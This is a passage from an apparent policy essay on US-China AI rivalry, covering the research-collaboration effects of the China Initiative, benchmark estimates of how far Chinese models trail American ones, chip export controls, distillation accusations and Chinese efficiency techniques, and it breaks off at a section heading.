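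Its effect went well beyond the people charged. In a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities, 16% of the scientists who had recently done research involving China said they had ended or suspended a collaboration there early or unexpectedly. The most common reason they gave was that they wanted to keep their distance because of the initiative.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, measured what this did to scientists in China. They compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans but never with Europeans to 17,858 who had worked closely with Europeans but never with Americans. They grouped them by their co-authors from 2008 to 2012 and followed them from 2013 to 2021. Chinese science was growing very fast, so comparing results before and after 2018 would have hidden any loss. The researchers with European ties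 show how the others would probably have done without the American restrictions.

After 2018, the researchers with American ties wrote about 7% fewer papers with Americans, measured against the other group's papers with Europeans. The drop was about 14% in the most-cited 5% of journals. They found new partners elsewhere, so they were as likely as before to gain a new co-author in a given year, but their co-authors were less accomplished on average. The number of papers they published fell only slightly, but citations to their work fell by 6% and their papers in top journals fell by about 9%.

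Aghion and colleagues found a loss about as large as if each joint paper had depended entirely on its American author. If losing an American had reduced output only by that person's share of the authorship, such as a quarter of a paper with four authors, the total loss would have been about a fourth as large. As in the First World War, the strongest researchers lost the most, and so did those in fields that Americans dominated.

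Aghion and colleagues extend the result to the whole country and estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. They put the loss across all journals at about 4%. They call the national effect relatively modest because the restrictions touched a small share of Chinese research and output in top journals kept rising. The 72,000 is a back-of-the-envelope figure that assumes each lost collaboration reduced output as much as those in the sample, which leaves out researchers with ties to both regions, who tended to rank higher. The period also includes the pandemic, and the European comparison removes the pandemic's effect only if it disrupted both sets of partnerships equally.

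Aghion and colleagues report that other researchers have found smaller effects or none. In 2024, Li and Wang used a similar design and also found harm to Chinese researchers, but considerably less. Flynn and colleagues compared Chinese authors who cited American research with those who cited British research, and found no difference in how their productivity changed after 2018.

The studies measured different losses. After 2018, a Chinese scientist who had written papers with Americans lost a partner, but one who had only cited American papers could still download them. In 1917, an American biochemist lost both the colleagues and the journals. The earlier break therefore probably did more harm than a ban on joint projects would do today, as long as both countries keep publishing.

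### Costs on the American side

The restrictions hurt American scientists too. Aghion and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues found losses per person among American life scientists with Chinese co-authors about as large as those in China. But more people were exposed in China, where 146,000 researchers worked with Americans in 2018, while 99,000 researchers in the United States worked with Chinese colleagues. China also relied more on collaboration for its research in leading journals. About half of its papers in those journals had an author who worked or had worked in the United States, while about a third of American papers had an author with a past or present Chinese affiliation. If the aim was to slow Chinese science more than American science, the restrictions probably worked, though they also did considerable harm to American science.

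Some of the affected Americans responded by changing what they studied. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors against 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. They also moved further from their earlier topics, as measured by whether their new papers cited the same journals as their old ones. One well-known example is Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

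Scientists who changed topic lost less funding on average, but switching gave no clear protection to scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In the fields most exposed to the rivalry, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, those who switched lost even more funding. Scientists chose whether to switch, so those who did may have had more options to begin with. Papers on a new topic also tended to attract fewer citations.

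By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. Those who stopped were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. A scientist who joined a company or a classified project and stopped publishing would look the same in these data as one who gave up research.

These changes may also have reduced how much Americans could see of Chinese science, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether anyone in Washington judged it less accurately as a result.

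### Papers on artificial intelligence

No equally clean experiment exists for AI research, but there are long-run counts of who works with whom. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, used almost two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. Raw counts favour big countries. In 2021, for instance, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but these made up 5% of Italy's international papers and about 15% of Tunisia's. To adjust for size, the researchers tested whether each pair of countries worked together more or less than expected under a model that randomly shuffled the links while keeping, on average, each country's number of partners and total number of collaborations.

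American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together over time and cited each other more, but from 2000 to 2021 both numbers fell increasingly short of what the model predicted. Bucknall and colleagues found that no other two countries write more papers together. The two findings are consistent because the United States and China are so large that even an unusually weak tie produces many papers. The relative decline began long before the China Initiative, so the restrictions of 2018 can't have started it.

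The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that joint American and Chinese research in several critical technologies grew in absolute terms for decades and peaked in 2019. The United States remained China's largest research partner after the peak. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) also found rapid convergence followed by recent divergence across all the sciences.

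Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States in AI research and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have moved towards China and away from the United States, while Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands have moved closer to both. Gallo and colleagues regard these last six countries as bridges. A researcher in Toronto who works with colleagues in Beijing and Boston can tell each about the other's work, so ending direct contact between China and the United States might reduce what each knows about the other's research by less than one would expect from the bilateral figures. Such indirect links would also make it harder for either government to keep published ideas from the other.

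By one measure, Chinese AI research had caught up before the ties weakened. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, found that Chinese researchers took up the same topics later than Americans until 2018, when the delay disappeared. They suggest that China may now be on an independent trajectory. The result could equally mean that the two communities were so closely connected that they took up new ideas at the same time. Min and colleagues themselves cite open access to papers and algorithms as one reason for China's rapid progress.

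### Why joint papers get more citations

Min and colleagues also mention that AI papers co-written by American and Chinese authors are cited more than papers from either country alone. Part of the difference probably comes from who collaborates, though supporters of open exchange can take it as evidence that collaboration improves research.

Joint papers can be cited more than domestic ones even if collaboration adds nothing, because stronger researchers may collaborate more. Suppose strong researchers average 20 citations a paper and weaker ones 5, whoever they work with. If strong researchers write 80% of the joint papers and 20% of the domestic ones, the joint papers will average 17 citations and the domestic papers 8. The assumption that stronger researchers collaborate more is realistic. In Aghion and colleagues' data, Chinese researchers with close ties to both the United States and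 Europe had published more and had better citation records than those with ties to only one, who ranked above those without strong ties to either. Iaria and colleagues describe the same problem with frontier research in an article for VoxEU. Scientists who cite the best work also write more successful papers, but this may only show that very productive scientists cite each other.

Joint papers also have a larger home audience. Scientists cite research from their own country more than foreign research, and a paper with authors in two countries counts as home research in both, so it could receive more citations than an equally good paper from one country.

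A better test is to compare the same researchers before and after they lose their partners, since their ability is unlikely to change overnight. Aghion and colleagues did roughly this and found losses of 6% in citations and 9% in top-journal papers, which suggests that collaboration itself has some value. But those figures are averages across many sciences, and the benefit in AI could be larger or smaller.

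### From published papers to surprise leaps

A country's published research can fall while its capability rises. In the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber recruited a team to develop poison gas for Germany, and the team included seven past or future Nobel laureates. The time they spent on weapons would count as lost output in a study of journals. A study that estimates the value of foreign research can guard against this error by leaving out the chemists, but a government worried about its rival would be most interested in those chemists.

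This problem is worse for AI, because neither an unreleased model nor the computing power behind it appears in a database of papers. The AI papers that Gallo and colleagues studied also end in 2021, before the chip controls. A Chinese company could make a large advance without changing any of the numbers in these studies.

None of the studies includes one country's forecast of the other's progress, so none can test whether cutting exchange leads to surprise leaps. They do weaken the argument that isolation causes such leaps by pushing scientists to find better methods. If isolation usually had this effect, some of those who lost the most contact should have done unusually well, but in both episodes the strongest researchers suffered the largest losses. These results are averages, so they could still hide a few exceptions, and one exception would be enough for a surprise leap.

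The studies also settle part of the disagreement between Amodei and Sacks. Restrictions on research ties did weaken Chinese science, at least for a few years. It is harder to say how much they hid Chinese science from Americans. Aghion and colleagues report that Flynn and colleagues found Chinese authors cited American authors less after the China Initiative, while American authors cited Chinese authors as much as before. So Americans don't seem to have lost sight of published Chinese work, though the Chinese may have been paying less attention to American work. But citations only show which papers people used. They leave out what a co-author mentions in conversation about a failed experiment or a laboratory that has just stopped publishing, which may be more useful for judging what a rival will do next.

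## Measurement: how far apart American and Chinese AI are, and who was surprised

Test scores compare American and Chinese AI more directly than papers do, because anyone with access to two models can give both the same questions. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Others put the gap at a few weeks, or at 3%. These estimates conflict less than they seem, because analysts choose different tests and convert the scores in different ways.

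### How analysts turn scores into months

A single test soon stops being useful for comparison, because the best models get nearly everything right. Analysts therefore combine many tests into one score, using a method borrowed from school examinations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*. As CAISI (2026) explains, the model's chance of answering correctly is then

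1 / [1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)],

and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The next step is to find out when the leading country reached the follower's score. DeepSeek's R1 model scores between two models from the American developer OpenAI on Epoch's index.

| Model | Release date | Score |
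|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 139.33 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 |

R1 scored higher than o1-mini, which was 130 days old, and lower than another American model that was 34 days old, so its lag was between 1.1 and 4.3 months. A straight line between the two American scores gives a single estimate. R1 scored 2.69 points above o1-mini, which is 45% of the 6.03-point gap between the American models. 45% of the way through the 96 days between their releases is about 25 October 2024, which was 87 days, or 2.9 months, before R1 came out.

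The estimated gap isn't precise to a tenth of a month. R1's score has a margin of error from 136.87 to 141.20, which alone moves the estimate from 4.1 months to 1.9. The scores also come from two editions of Epoch's tables, which differ slightly.

This calculation gives the backward lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes it from the forward lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward lag matters more to a government deciding how long it can pause, but it has to be a forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 put the backward lag at about five months. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027, which is a forward lag of 11 months.

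### The estimates for 2025 and 2026

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's general index from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The four-month minimum is closer to R1's lag counted from o1-mini than to the interpolated figure, so Epoch may have used the cruder method.

CAISI, the US testing centre, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones. That November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far, but still behind the American leaders. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, after tests in cyber security, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

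The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a narrower comparison, between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks only. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open models it tested were Chinese. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the second figure less because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did little to improve their performance.

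By late November, discussion had turned to a widening gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and warns that the gap could reach nine months. He also cites scores of 65 and 47 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company. However, the company had changed its method, so the 18-point difference is weak evidence about the trend.

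| Date of estimate | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
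| November 2026 | Ahmed | GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5, relaying Epoch | 6 to 7 months, perhaps widening to 9 |

It is hard to find a trend in these figures. The American centre's estimate fell from eight months to six between May and July, but only because it was testing a new model from a different company. The centre had earlier described the gap as widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that the gap is roughly constant on another index. A lag also grows by a month every month until the follower releases something better, so estimates made just after a big Chinese release will look the most alarming to Americans.

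### Why 3% and six months can both be right

In October 2026 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper China Daily, reported that the leading Chinese models were about 3% behind the leading American ones, the smallest difference on record. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company. Bloomberg's earlier figures, in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), were 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. The October figure compares scores on a public set of tests called LiveBench. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of just under 3% of the higher score. Caixin Global (2026) reports a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, 2.7% for March 2026.

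The size of such a percentage depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In May, the American testing centre rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, which affects scores on easy and difficult tests very differently.

| Share of tasks V4 Pro solves | Share GPT-5.5 should solve | Difference |
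|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 80% | 98% | 18 points |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |

The real results followed this pattern. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but 44% on a private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would conclude that the two models were nearly equal, but the centre estimated that V4 Pro lagged by eight months overall.

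The choice of tests matters as much as the units. On the tests DeepSeek published, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. The American centre chose its tests before seeing the results, and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The centre isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. But choosing the tests in advance makes it harder to favour one side.

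Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months, or about 7 points. The leading models have improved by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points should take nearly seven months. The American models had probably jumped ahead recently. A jump immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't lengthen the lag in months, which measures how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now.

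### Was DeepSeek's R1 a surprise leap?

R1's release in January 2025 is the event people most often cite as a Chinese surprise. Testing it against the definition of a surprise leap requires an estimate made beforehand, and the available ones are poor. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead when Washington first restricted chip sales in October 2022, but that estimate was more than two years old by the time R1 was released. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind until DeepSeek emerged, but he gave that estimate in hindsight.

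Epoch later calculated that the lag never exceeded 14 months from 2023 onwards, so anyone who still believed in a gap of two or three years was wrong before R1 came out. R1's release led them to correct that belief, but most of the catching up had happened earlier.

An analyst who had followed the scores closely might have expected a lag of seven months, give or take three. If she interpolated, the lag was 2.9 months, which is below that range, so R1 would have surprised her. If she counted from o1-mini, the lag was 4.3 months, which is within it. R1 was a strong release at the short end of what the trend allowed. Whether it counts as a surprise leap depends on how the lag is measured, a choice of method that most of the people it shocked had never heard of.

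The cost claim probably shocked people more than the scores. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI risk, recalls that DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for just $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. DeepSeek's technical report gave that figure for V3, the model on which it built R1. The figure covered only the final training run, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments, so the figure is not comparable to an American company's whole research budget.

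A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock-market history. The fall is better evidence of what people believed than a headline is, because investors had money at stake. But Nvidia's share price depends on how many chips investors expect AI companies to buy, so it could have fallen because good models suddenly seemed cheap to train, even if nobody had changed their mind about how far behind China was.

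The gap then widened, but this caused much less surprise. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.26 on Epoch's index, a level American models had reached just under four months earlier. DeepSeek's V3.2, released that December, scored 144.60, which American models had reached eight months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, so the true change may have been smaller, but the lag of new Chinese releases seems to have doubled in under five months.

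### Kimi K3

Officials had much better forecasts by the time Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 immediately ranked first for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) on Arena, a site that ranks models, and third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. Chow writes that America's lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington.

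"Weeks" was accurate on the Artificial Analysis index, where scaling01 calculates that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or about five to seven weeks. On Epoch's index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, based on scaling01's preliminary score. On difficult mathematics, it was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and multi-step tasks that a model works through on its own, and K3 was good at both.

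The British and American government institutes jointly tested K3's cyber abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

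So K3 beat the forecast of six to 12 months by a month or two in general ability and by much more in web coding, but did not beat it in cyber attack. It didn't fulfil Elon Musk's prediction that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, since it lost to Fable on 23 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that newer American models had pushed K3 down to ninth place by mid-September.

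Even people who follow Chinese AI closely keep being surprised. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an AI researcher writing about Z.ai's August release admits to a kind of denial and asks, "how do they keep doing this?" If strong Chinese models arrive every few months and each one seems unbelievable, observers' expectations are probably too low, or at least slow to change.

### How each side watches the other

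Outsiders can evaluate a model best when its weights are open. When the American testing centre evaluated GLM-5.2, it downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. It didn't need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not tell what the testers asked the model. The British and American institutes had to evaluate K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

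Such limits will become more common if Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as MacCarthy says they are starting to do. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through the company's own service. A foreign government can still test such a model, but it has to send its questions to the developer's servers, so they are no longer very private.

Most leading American models are closed, so China already depends on access to hosted models. Its analysts can read published scores and the long safety documents that American companies issue. Some Chinese engineers also use the models through proxies, on a very large scale. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic complains that this is distillation, but a company that has exchanged that many messages with a model also knows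 a great deal about what it can do. Americans learn something about Chinese methods from Anthropic's count, so cutting off this traffic would leave each side knowing somewhat less about the other.

Published papers reveal methods, though companies can publish late or leave out what matters. Chip counts are a rougher guide. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and reports researchers' estimate that on computing power alone China should be about 13 months behind. Its own figure for the gap, averaged over dozens of tests, is six and a half months, so an analyst who counted only chips would have overestimated the gap by about half a year. The difference has several causes, and distillation is the most disputed.

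Intelligence agencies may know more, but outsiders can't check. In a rare public disclosure on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Their statement included no estimate of what unreleased Chinese models could do.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's many scattered developers make surprise more likely. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. Heavy use doesn't prove capability, and none of these companies has overtaken the American leaders in general ability. But a Chinese analyst can cover most of the American frontier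 by watching three companies, while an American who followed only the well-known Chinese laboratories would have missed LongCat.

These measurements leave out military systems, which neither country submits to public tests. A military model may be a civilian one with extra training on secret data, in which case the civilian model's score would be a poor guide to the military version.

### The view from Beijing

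Chinese analysts are most exposed to surprise when American developers withhold models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to it. Its staff had been using a version since 24 February, though scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the same version. The public got a model of about the same general ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. A Chinese analyst who judged American progress by the models he could use would by then have been 15 weeks out of date, counting from 24 February, in addition to any error in his tests.

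Anthropic published scores when it announced Mythos Preview, so the restricted release hid less than full secrecy would have. From April, Beijing could know roughly how good the model was but could not verify the scores. The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models made verification even harder for allies and rivals.

Mythos Preview surprised even people who had access to it. AISI, a British institute, had been tracking how quickly AI improved at cyber tasks, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond its trends. On the American testing centre's measure of how far a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview later scored 57%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. This looks more like a surprise leap than anything China released in 2025 or 2026. But the failed forecast was AISI's. Showing that Beijing was surprised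 would require a Chinese estimate from before April, which Chinese agencies have no reason to publish.

Withholding American models also made Chinese AI look closer to American AI than it was. In July scaling01 argued that American developers were holding back their strongest models, partly because of legal uncertainty over releasing systems with dangerous abilities, and that nobody would be talking about China catching up if the next generation had already been released. K3's fall to ninth place within two months of its release supports this. American secrecy about Mythos may have added to American alarm about K3, as secrecy about the U-2 photographs added to the alarm after Sputnik.

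### Does fear of China outrun the evidence?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks American anxiety about Chinese AI is no longer based on measurement. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

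Qian says that people who accept that Chinese models are behind on tests still find other reasons to worry. Some point to inputs such as talent, electricity and data, and others to what happens after models are built, such as sales, the popularity of open models and use across the economy. She argues that these people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity doesn't help much without advanced chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although a few famous researchers have returned to China. Qian doubts that any of these advantages would let China take the lead during a limited American slowdown.

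Reactions to K3 fit her account. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, took the release as proof that the United States could not afford to slow AI down with heavy regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Had the American lead been larger, he could have opposed regulation just the same, on the grounds that the lead needed protecting.

Benchmarks leave out much of what matters. Gul expects different Chinese companies to lead in different fields, as ByteDance has in video generation, without any ever topping a general ranking. A country could also gain more from using a slightly worse model widely than from having the best one. And public tests can't rule out the existence of a strong unreleased model.

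These objections are fair, but they don't all favour China. Scaling01 lists several factors missing from benchmarks that probably make the American lead larger than it looks, including how many copies of a model a country can run at once, how efficiently the models reason, and the extra weeks American companies spend on safety testing. Hidden models are at least as likely to be American, because Chinese companies release theirs so quickly. The possibility of a secret Chinese breakthrough justifies keeping a margin and looking harder for evidence. But it is no guide to how large the margin should be, because no measured lead, however long, would rule out a model that nobody has seen.

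## Observed effects: what chip and model restrictions did to Chinese AI

During four years of American chip controls, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. Critics say the controls have failed, or have even made Chinese engineers more inventive. Supporters say China would have caught up without the controls. Test scores can't settle the argument because they don't measure what developers needed to build a model.

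### Four years of chip controls

The US Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. The controls defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

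New rules in October 2023 closed this gap. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, they replaced the connection speed test with one based on performance density (roughly, computing power relative to the chip's size) and extended licensing to 43 countries to catch chips that reach China through middlemen. In December 2024 the department turned to China's own chip production with a package described in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that runs export controls.

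Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It had stopped sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had weakened for China, in April 2025, but allowed them again in July. In January 2026 the administration moved the stronger H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that few orders had come, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed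 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese companies rented computing power on chips they couldn't buy. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. 80,000 Hours reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

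The November 2026 rule targets this trade. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, about 330 of its newer ones. The rule also applies if the data centre trains the model itself and hands it over, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Existing operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences.

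The threshold is low but not negligible. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same run would take about five months on 750 similar chips. The engineers in Malaysia had about 2,400 chips, assuming the usual eight per server.

BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. This surprised lawyers, because in May 2025 the bureau had called such rentals only a red flag for possible military use. Companies rented openly for three years, so China's progress in that time shows what happened under controls with a large gap, not under a full cut-off. Trade responded quickly where governments enforced the rules. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according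 to 80,000 Hours.

The US government has also used export law to restrict access to finished models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it told Anthropic in June 2026 to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, then exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for the more specialised model. American rules cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

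### Distillation and the accusations

Distillation is another way around the chip controls. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers, and on any reasoning it shows, avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. Developers often distil their own models to make a small one behave like a large one. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

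Early in 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, though better detection may explain part of the rise. On 8 September the FBI and other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They said this was done "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it.

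China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said companies everywhere use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext. Moonshot had already said in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much they helped. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and that Chinese researchers have published genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter chip controls, so its claims alone aren't enough to establish how much those companies depend on Claude.

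If the agencies are right, China should be unlikely to overtake the United States by surprise, because a model trained mostly on another model's answers will struggle to go beyond them. Bessent drew this conclusion when he said that China distils American models and "can never get ahead of us". The same copying would then be poor evidence that China is about to take the lead.

### Getting more from each chip

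Chinese developers have also reduced the amount of computation their models need. Many of the reductions come from changes to attention, the step in which a language model relates each token, usually a word or part of a word, to the tokens before it. The standard method compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a text a hundred times longer needs about 5 billion, or ten thousand times as many.

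DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in September 2025, first makes a quick estimate of which earlier tokens matter, then does the full comparison for only the 2,048 that score highest. At the end of a 100,000-token text, this removes about 98% of the full comparisons. The total saving in computation is smaller, because the quick estimate still covers every token and the rest of the model needs as much computation as before. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the method.

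With linear attention, the model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token instead of looking back at earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text only doubles the work. But the summary loses details, such as a name mentioned once 50,000 tokens earlier, so Moonshot's hybrid method keeps one layer of standard attention for every three linear layers. Its paper *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports using up to 75% less memory to store the text so far, roughly as expected if three layers in four no longer store it. It also reports generating text up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens.

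Low-precision arithmetic rounds the numbers inside a model to fewer bits. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at 16 bits each, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits also move through a chip faster, and chips built for 8-bit arithmetic roughly double their peak speed when they use 8 bits instead of 16. DeepSeek did most of V3's training calculations in 8 bits, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking runs at 4 bits. Chan notes that very coarse rounding can make a model worse.

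These savings don't simply multiply, because sparse and linear attention address the same problem and both matter most for long texts. The largest reported savings are for running a model rather than training it, and running models may be where Chinese companies most needed help. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that the chip shortage hurt them more in serving users than in training. Days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was extremely slow.

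None of these methods stayed within one company or was invented from scratch in China. Z.ai had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention by April 2026. Moonshot's linear attention refines a design by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nvidia. American companies and chipmakers are also working on 4-bit arithmetic. So far the Chinese companies have mostly published such methods. Publishing them lets both countries use them, so it does little to change the gap between the two.

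### Does scarcity breed invention?

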